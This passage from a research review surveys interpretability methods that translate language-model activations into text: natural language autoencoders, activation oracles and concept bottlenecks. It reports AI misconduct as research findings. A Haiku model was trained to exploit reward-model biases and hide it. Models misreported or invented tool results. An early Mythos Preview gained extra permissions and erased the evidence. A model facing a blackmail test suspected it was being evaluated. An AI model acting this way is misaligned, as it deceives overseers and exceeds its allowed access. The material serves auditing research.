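The text stays readable because both models start with what they learned from human writing and from Claude's summaries. A KL divergence penalty also discourages the verbalizer from moving far from its starting point, so training mainly explores descriptions that a language model would be fairly likely to write anyway. At the end of training, the text still has the layout of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings, although the writing is worse.

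So the human concepts come from the starting models, and the activations only help to select among them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that they used leading instructions for the summaries, asking Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about. They say this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. If the target model used a concept that people don't have, the verbalizer would have to approximate it with familiar words or give a familiar word a private meaning, as Gemma did with "lack".

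The researchers looked for private meanings by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Translation would probably destroy a private meaning, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but this also removes ordinary information.

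The verbalizer could also earn a high reward by copying the text that the target had read. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, which is too short to copy all of the longer texts that some training activations came from. But some descriptions quote whole sentences, and the researchers expect that training for much longer could make this worse.

### A reply in Russian and a rigged tool

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about a distressing personal situation and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to the activations throughout the conversation. The descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

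They found the same pattern in four other conversations, in which the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote anything in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

The researchers wondered whether someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in their original languages. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for small clues to the user's "real" native language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this. Questioning an activation oracle probably wouldn't have led to this discovery, because nobody had reason to ask about the user's native language. Even if someone had asked, a "yes" would have been weaker evidence, because the question itself suggests the answer.

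In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had already worked out 491 before it used the tool, and it relied on that answer when it replied.

To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it influenced the reply more than the feature for the tool's result did.

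The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the misreported number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from but doesn't test this inference.

### The auditing benchmark

Both of those cases began with behaviour people had already noticed. To test whether NLAs can help find a hidden cause, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. It was trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study described 52 supposed biases in these models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal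 that it was doing so.

The auditor was an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could talk to the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the model's biases by establishing that the model had learned about them as a documented phenomenon. Noticing individual biases, such as putting chocolate in everything, was not enough.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while auditors without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for reading internal states. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it and applied the NLA to the response. The NLA's descriptions identified the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but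 none for the idea that connected the quirks.

NLAs also helped when the auditor could search all the training data. But when it could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, it often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

These results are promising, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to train the NLA on. In this test, the researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but never reward models.

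It is also unclear how much of the NLA's output came from the activations. Its training texts did not include the invented study, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it started with what that model had learned. An activation that represented only "odd recipe" might have been enough for the verbalizer to produce the study from that prior learning. The output would still be a useful clue for an auditor, but it would not be a translation of the target's internal state.

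The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internal states, which the earlier rules had undervalued. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, but it means the results aren't directly comparable with those of earlier audits.

NLAs take a lot of computation to train and run, which limits how an auditor can use them. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 hours on a somewhat newer processor. A trained NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Running it on every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose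 which parts to read. A probe takes almost no computation to run and can check every token.

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of translator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLA verbalizers to answer questions, and the verbalizers did better than a model with no earlier training in reading activations. But earlier training in reproducing the preceding text often worked about as well and took fewer resources. Bauer and colleagues still expect NLAs to become the better preparation for oracles.

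### One reader for several models

Most of these translators are copies of the model they read, so each new model needs a new translator. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single translator that can work with several models. A smaller network, called an adapter, converts an activation from the model being read into a series of vectors that the translator can process as if they were words. Researchers train one adapter for each model and layer. The adapter first learns to help the translator reconstruct the text that produced an activation, and then both learn to answer questions about that text.

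The method worked when Qwen3, a model with 4 billion parameters, read activations from models in the Llama, Gemma and Yi families. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its meaning matched a reference answer. On activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Qwen scored 0.369, a copy of Llama scored 0.379, and an activation oracle scored 0.362. Qwen's best score, 0.377, was on a Yi model with 34 billion parameters, so the reader can be much smaller than the model it reads. The researchers could also reuse a reader trained on one model and train only a new adapter for the next, but this lowered its score on Llama to 0.346.

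The default adapter has about 241 million adjustable settings, far more than a simple linear map, which again raises the concern that a powerful enough map could produce the right answers by itself. The researchers partly tested this by removing the adapter's output. The reader's answers still took the right form, but it did much worse at retrieving facts and summarising texts, so the activations had been supplying information. However, the questions were about short passages (at most 64 tokens) that the other model had just read. A good score therefore shows that the reader can recover what was in the passage, but not what the other model concluded from it.

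*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reader did better on activations from larger models than readers built from those models. This conflicts with earlier work, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, in which models explained their own computations better than other models could. In the Universal Activation Verbalizer tests, models were usually slightly better than other models at reading their own activations, but for the smaller Gemma model the difference was too small to tell from chance.

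## Whether the text is true of the state it describes

A description of an activation can be false even if it is readable, informative and sufficient. It is readable if a person can understand it, and informative if that person can use it to answer questions, such as what the model was reading about. It is sufficient if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. It is faithful only if it is true of the internal state and depends on that state. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) directly rewards only sufficiency, so faithfulness needs separate evidence.

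### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a verbalizer that describes a state in two parts. The first part identifies the state by the apologetic words that activate it, such as "sorry", and may contain everything the reconstructor needs. The second explains the state as the model's decision to soften bad news. If this explanation adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it or replacing it with a false one would not change the score.

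| Explanation | Reconstruction | Predicted effect of strengthening the state |
|---|---|---|
| The model is deciding to soften bad news | good | gentler wording |
| None | equally good | no prediction |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class | equally good | different assumptions about the reader |

An inspector could tell the two explanations apart by strengthening the state and reading the model's output, much as Anthropic's researchers tested the label "Texas" by swapping in "California". The reconstruction score would not help, because it measures only how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

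In practice, changing an explanation usually moves the rebuilt activation a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the explanation then gets credit for moving the activation closer to the original, whether or not the explanation is true. A test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is consistent with this. They deleted single claims about the input text from NLA descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These patterns held only on average, so the change in reconstruction is a poor test of any single claim. The test also didn't cover claims about what the model was thinking.

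### Answers that don't need the activation

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so a correct answer may come from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if people can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They first checked whether a common benchmark, which asks for facts such as the currency of the United States, requires such information. They compared the verbalizer, which gets activations from a model that has read a text about the subject, with an ordinary copy of the same model that got the text instead.

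With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a decoder trained by Pan and colleagues' method answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and so did the copy without activations. With Ministral, a model of the same size, the copy scored 68 per cent and the decoder 61. Patchscopes scored 38 per cent on Llama and 27 per cent on Ministral.

The decoder never saw the text, so it must have got something from the activations, but it might have recovered only the text and then answered as any language model would. To test this text-inversion objection, Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the text from the activations, then gave an ordinary Llama model the rebuilt text and the question. The Llama model got 82 per cent of the currencies right, compared with the decoder's 79, and 76 per cent of the athletes' sports, compared with the decoder's 84. Much of the decoder's success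 could therefore come from information that anyone could get by reading the input.

They then trained the target model on biographies of invented people, which gave it knowledge that the verbalizers lacked. When the biographies used made-up countries, foods and games, both verbalizers scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the answers. Another version used real attributes but shuffled them so that they no longer fitted stereotypes about the people's names. The verbalizers' answers matched the stereotypes more closely than what the target model had learned.

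The most worrying result came from the opposite arrangement, in which Li and colleagues trained verbalizers on the invented biographies and applied them to a Llama model that had never seen the biographies. The verbalizers gave the biographies' answers 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the method and the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but none can have come from the Llama model's activations.

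Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles recovered some facts about invented people from activations, so verbalizers can sometimes read what a model knows. But the experiments above show that a correct answer is weak evidence of this when the verbalizer could have known it already. The same problem affects tests of NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of their quantitative tests. They use these tests only to compare one NLA with another.

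### Questions that nearby text can't answer

A better test uses a question that nobody could answer from the words around the activation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes three such tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the oracle did badly on all of them.

In the first test, Qwen had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict the answer from Qwen's activations just before Qwen gave it. The oracle kept predicting 10 or 12, even when the answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely guesses.

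The researchers tested for sycophancy using moral dilemmas in which Qwen changed its answer once the prompt contained a hint about the user's preference. Qwen's written reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the hint. The oracle scored between 0.55 and 0.60 at detecting the user's influence, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high. All these scores are imprecise because the dataset had only ten prompts with the hint and ten without.

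For the remaining test, they wrote pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a crucial fact, and inserted identical neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", into Qwen's reasoning on both. If the oracle could read Qwen's confusion, its answers should have differed between the two, but they agreed in 53 of 54 cases. The oracle reported missing information 59 per cent of the time even when the puzzle was complete, and it almost never identified what was missing. The oracle's limitations might not fully explain these results, because Qwen's activations on such bland phrases may contain little trace of its confusion.

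The oracle's answers were often too vague to be wrong. An AI judge classed 49.4 per cent of them as generic, for example an answer that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were plainly false, as when Qwen was working on arrangements of plates and the oracle reported that Qwen was considering the letters in "BANANA". The target models lie about topics censored in China, and the oracle answered questions on these topics at least as well without activations as with them. It had started as a copy of Qwen and already contained the facts.

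Some results were better. When the researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the model's activations, the oracle detected it before the text showed any change. When given four possible explanations for a change in Qwen's reasoning, the oracle chose the right one 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a language model that saw only the same few words. But that test had 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

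### How many claims are false

NLAs are not asked questions that could suggest an answer, but their descriptions still contain many invented details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare NLA descriptions with the text the target model had read. For the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, the judge found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

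Even so, a judge that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. A description can evidently convey the subject and direction of a text while getting most of the details wrong.

These error rates come from checking the descriptions against the text rather than the activation, so they are an imperfect guide to faithfulness. If a model plans to end a line with "rabbit", a description of that plan may be true of its internal state even if nothing in the text so far supports it. But this can't explain three wrong names for a man whose real name the text has just given.

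Better reconstruction doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat as they trained NLAs for Claude models. Lek and colleagues trained three open models by the same method and found that unsupported content increased during training, by up to 11 percentage points. They also cite work by Zhang and Turner, who found that NLAs with different starting points rebuilt activations about equally well even though their descriptions differed in plausibility.

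Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest two ways to decide which claims to trust. Broad themes are more often right than details. For example, an NLA described a passage as mentioning "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a Korean chronicle, when the passage was about Korean historical records but didn't name that chronicle. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more often true. But repetition isn't independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations can be similar and the same verbalizer may make the same mistake on each.

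### False words that help the reconstruction

A false claim might be harmless padding, or the reconstructor might depend on it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this for 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Let *r*(*z*) be the reconstruction score of a description *z*, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed one claim *c* at a time to a false alternative and measured the drop:

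Δ*r*(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with *c* changed).

The full descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1 per cent of the claims, about 32 of the 1,517. With a threshold of 0.02, the share was 4.2 per cent, and with 0.10 it was 1.6 per cent. These figures are lower bounds because the test often misses what an activation encodes. In one check, the activation was known to encode a topic, and the test detected it only 28 per cent of the time.

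Changing the wording of the whole description had a clearer effect. Paraphrasing it kept 89 per cent of the score, but hiding its content words left only 4 per cent. The reconstructor therefore seems to use the general meaning and little of the detail. In this NLA, many of the details were probably never in the activation, since probes recovered specific facts only slightly better than chance.

Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on stories made from a template. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, then an activity and something the character finds. Dingeto reads the activation after the object but before the activity, when the model hasn't yet received the rest of the story. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description placed her at the market with a mirror, and it scored 0.94.

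| Claim in the description | True of the story? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| at the market | no, the forest | 0.10 |
| carrying a mirror | no, a compass | 0.11 |
| goes on to paint | no, to juggle | 0.14 |
| finds a shell | no, a bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended strongly on three false claims and hardly at all on the one true claim. The verbalizer and the reconstructor had apparently learned during joint training to use "market", "mirror" and "paint" as a private code for something in the activation. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor trained without this verbalizer's output, the share of these coded words that affected the score fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims continued to matter, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

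Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used paraphrases and French translations to look for codes in the Claude NLAs and found little sign of any. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or the order of points, but weaker evidence against the kind in Mia's story. A French translation would turn "market" into "marché", and a reconstructor that can process French could still map that word to whatever "market" had stood for. Replacing the reconstructor would be a better test.

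The toy stories used only a few dozen content words, which may have made codes unusually easy to learn. But Dingeto also trained an NLA on Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters. The reconstruction depended on 48 per cent of the content words in its descriptions, while only 6 per cent of them were true of the text. No one yet knows how common such codes are in large models.

### Editing the description

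If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit".

1. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
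2. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations, and they subtracted the first from the second to get a direction, Δ.
3. They added Δ to the model's real activation *h* at the line break, scaled by a chosen strength α:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖.

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

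The edited description in this experiment contains the word "mouse", so Δ might simply make the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also included a rule rewarding even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed the reward for even numbers in the descriptions to a penalty. Adding the resulting direction made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur on Anthropic's public service.

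Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which Δ carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. The experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since the edit could work the same way on any of them.

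### Attempts to make the text more accurate

The simplest fix is to write several descriptions and keep the most accurate. Dingeto had an AI judge with access to the source text choose the best of five, but this lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent, apparently because accurate descriptions were too rare among the candidates. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on didn't work either. The reward rose because the verbalizer changed the form of its sentences, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement.

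Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward instead. In standard training, the reconstructor makes a single guess, and the best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south is useful, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best single guess therefore has the same expected squared error with or without the description, so the description earns no extra reward.

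An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, *x* = *ah* + *b*ε, where ε is random noise and *a*² + *b*² = 1. The reconstructor has to remove the noise with the description's help. Suppose the true arrow points east, so *h* = (1, 0), and *a* is 0.8. The noisy copy might be (0.5, 0.5), which fits east and north equally well. Without the description, the best estimate of *h* is about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. The description rules out north, which moves the best estimate to about (0.80, 0) and cuts the error to 0.04, so the description now earns a higher reward than an uninformative one.

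Flow-NLA reduced the share of claims that the text contradicted or failed to support in all three models that Lek and colleagues tried.

| Target model | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 81.3% | 72.8% |

A judge's accuracy at classifying the source text from the descriptions changed by less than one point. Scores for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification fell by 2 points for Qwen and 4 for Apertus, and rose by 2.4 for Gemma. Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't directly discourage such claims because, like the old one, it depends only on how well the description helps to recover the activation.

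*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses one model to rebuild the source text from an activation and a separate model to answer questions using only the rebuilt text, so an inspector can read the intermediate step. The researchers sampled eight rebuilt versions of each text, scored them for gist, detail, and correct names and numbers, and trained the first model to prefer the better ones. After this training, the method scored up to 17.1 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method on questions about gist, and up to 9.3 points higher on questions about detail. On clinical summaries, the model invented patients' names far less often.

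The training also made the output more repetitive. In the version with the largest gain on gist, more than a third of the rebuilt texts were at least half repeated four-token sequences. A more basic limitation is that the training rewards accuracy about the input. If the target model misread a sentence, a faithful translation would report the misreading, but the training would give a higher reward for restoring the original sentence.

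### Tests that resemble an audit

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, chose tests closer to what an auditor wants to know and ran them on Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters. In one group of tests, the model had to judge a blogger's age, when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. It was more accurate working from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question.

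This is some of the best evidence against the text-inversion objection, because here the descriptions did better than the text. It isn't conclusive, because the verbalizer was trained on summaries in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed features useful for predicting a text. That training may have made it better than plain Qwen at noticing such features, in which case some of the inference could have happened in the verbalizer.

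Another test gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen chose the wrong option, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the square had misled it. The researchers checked the judge's answer by asking Qwen the same question without the square. Other tasks were impossible to complete because a required tool was broken, and Qwen reliably invented the missing result without admitting it. NLA descriptions of these moments sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen's internal state reflected the invention.

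The test of single-pass reasoning was meant to show whether an NLA can reveal steps that a model never writes down. Qwen had to answer mathematics problems immediately with a number, and the NLA produced five descriptions of Qwen's last activation before the answer. A judge then checked whether any of them mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula, which relates a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. But a plausible technique may not be the one Qwen used. A verbalizer that recovered the problem from the activation could guess a suitable method, just as the judge could. Bazzani and Mossing note that Hu and Greenblatt had run a similar test.

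Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA by giving it activations from many layers and a weighted mixture of earlier positions. They also added a final stage in which an AI judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The new version did better on most of their tests, and its claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The final stage had to be short because the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague when they applied the penalty throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

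Every score improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, scores for single-pass reasoning and for the period of a book declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer has limited space and gradually replaces information that auditors need with information that improves reconstruction more. An auditor therefore can't choose the best NLA by its reconstruction score.

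The scores for detecting a misleading hint stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, whatever the researchers changed. The activations may not contain the information, since the task requires knowing what Qwen would have done under a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

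### Beliefs that nobody can observe

All these tests have known answers, but auditors most want to use NLAs where nobody knows the answer. Bazzani and Mossing describe an investigation of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which devised a way to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model removed it to avoid detection. Anyone could check that the model removed the evidence, but its reason for doing so was much harder to verify.

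The most careful attempt at this kind of validation concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they changed conditions that should make that belief more or less likely. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to a test in any of them.

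- They compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 4 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and more than 5 per cent in 10 of the 16 tests. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.
- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. In all six tests where they tried both, measured awareness rose and fell as predicted.
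- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results show that the measure tracks something real, but not how strongly the model believes anything. The method flags a transcript if any of 50 descriptions refers to a test, which magnifies small error rates. If each description had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the method would flag about 39 per cent of ordinary transcripts. It can also completely miss the model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model stated this suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a statement didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only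 for comparisons.

Šekrst and Geld object that the state might represent something other than a belief. A state that responded to artificial prompts or to the format of a benchmark would also be more active in tests and less active after a realistic rewrite. The experiment with activations is somewhat harder to explain this way, because the researchers derived the direction from two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. But that direction could represent the topic of testing instead of the belief that a test is under way.

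An inspector who cannot observe a belief directly can still check some of what a verbalizer reports. Its claims about the text are easy to check, and Šekrst and Geld propose publishing the error rate for these claims and treating it as the minimum error rate to expect for claims that nobody can check. They also want reports to separate the words that identify a state from the explanation of what it does, and to label each explanation a hypothesis until it has passed an independent test. How much testing an explanation needs should depend on how serious a mistake would be.

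They suggest adapting the "rabbit" experiment. An inspector edits the explanation and checks whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score provides no support for the explanation. If it does, the inspector adds that change to the model's activation and compares the model's behaviour with what the explanation predicts. For example, if the explanation is that the model refused to blackmail someone because it suspected a test, removing the suspicion should make blackmail more likely. If the model refuses just as often, the explanation is probably wrong, provided the edit removed the suspicion. If blackmail becomes more common, the state affects the decision as a suspicion would, which matters for safety whether or not the state should be called a belief.

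## Training a program so that its states can be read

An inspector who translates a finished program has to work with whatever concepts it learned. The alternative is to change the training so that the program's states fit human concepts from the start. *From Found to Designed* (2026) describes this as making concepts a deliberate part of a language model's design, instead of trying to recover them afterwards.

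### Answering through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes values for a list of human-named variables before it produces an answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses this design to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. The first part of the model, *g*, turns an image *x* into ten values for features radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The second part, *f*, computes the grade, *f*(*g*(*x*)), from those ten values alone.

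Radiologists had labelled the training images with both the concepts and the grade. In one version, the two parts learn together by minimising

error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts.

A large λ keeps the ten values close to the radiologists' labels, while a very small λ lets the model use those values for anything that improves its prediction of the grade. In other versions, *g* learns from the concept labels alone and *f* learns separately.

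If a doctor notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change the bone spur value to "absent" and *f* will recompute the grade. This correction isn't possible in an ordinary network, which has no bone spur value to change.

At first, the design seemed to reduce accuracy very little. On the x-rays, the typical error was 0.42 of a grade with the bottleneck and 0.44 without it. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts, the jointly trained bottleneck model was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time and an ordinary network 17.5 per cent. Linear probes on the ordinary network got the attributes wrong 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models, so training for readability made the concepts easier to read.

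A short list also makes a program easier to check. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* calls a program interpretable to a user if running the program and translating its output always gives the same result as translating its input and reasoning in human terms. Nobody could compare the two results for every black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, because there are about 10³⁰ such images. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, so an inspector could check *f* on every one, although this would not establish that *g* had filled in the list correctly.

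### When the list is too short

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent bottleneck designs. Hard models pass on only a yes or no for each concept, while soft models pass on finer values, such as a probability of 0.93. The table gives the six designs' accuracy on three sets of images.

| | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts per class | 0.56 | 0.25 | 4 |
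| Hard models | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Soft models | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
| No bottleneck | 73% | 77% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. The hard models recognised these concepts with 98 per cent accuracy, so better recognition would hardly have helped. Even a classifier given the true concept labels identified the class with only about 12 per cent accuracy.

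The soft models used the same 40 concepts but did six times as well as that classifier, so their concept values must have contained information that the concept names don't describe.

### Information hidden in the named values

Suppose a model's value for "has wings" is 0.99 for sparrows and 0.96 for gulls. A reader takes both to mean "yes", but *f* can use the difference to tell the birds apart. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage of information about the final answer from leakage of information about other concepts on the list. Hard models round every value to yes or no, which removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.96, and Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in them.

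Leakage can occur even if *g* is trained to predict the concepts without using *f*'s task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that included neither. The correct answers were always "no", so they couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network distinguished them with 69 per cent accuracy using only the model's two outputs. The output for "is a 4" also reflects how much a digit resembles a 4, which gives some information about which digit it is.

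In another of their experiments, the task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the list named only the first two. They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The third number affects the answer only when the first two have different signs. A classifier that knows only those two signs therefore ties on a quarter of the comparisons and gets the rest right, for an AUC of 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its values for the first two numbers also encoded information about the third.

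Adding an unnamed value for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the model didn't reliably put the third number there. Anyone who took the named values literally would also have misjudged how much each one mattered to the answer.

A model can also predict concepts accurately from the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial images that gave a bird one unfamiliar attribute. The models detected it only 28 to 34 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, although most had recognised attributes in ordinary photographs with about 95 per cent accuracy. They had apparently learned which attributes go with each species. Similarly, a model might report that the diamond is in the vault because the rest of the room looks as it usually does when the diamond is there.

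### Allowing unnamed information

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, so an accurate model needs a way to use information the listed concepts don't cover. With 22 named bird attributes, a model with almost no leakage was 47.6 per cent accurate, while one that also had 500 unnamed values reached 73.3 per cent.

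*f* may use a copy of a named concept among the unnamed values, in which case correcting the named value would not change its answer. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that penalizes wrong answers when all the named values are replaced with the correct ones. Corrections then improved the model's answers. On average, the model's five most important inputs for each species included 4.3 of the five that the model with little leakage relied on, compared with 2.0 without the added loss.

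This is a good argument for allowing leakage if the aim is to let an expert correct a model. It is less reassuring for an inspector, because the 500 unnamed values could encode the fact the inspector is looking for.

Language models need some information beyond the named concepts to write fluently. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds a layer for this information and trains it until a classifier can no longer detect the named concepts in it. This keeps copies of those concepts out of the layer, but it doesn't show what else the layer contains.

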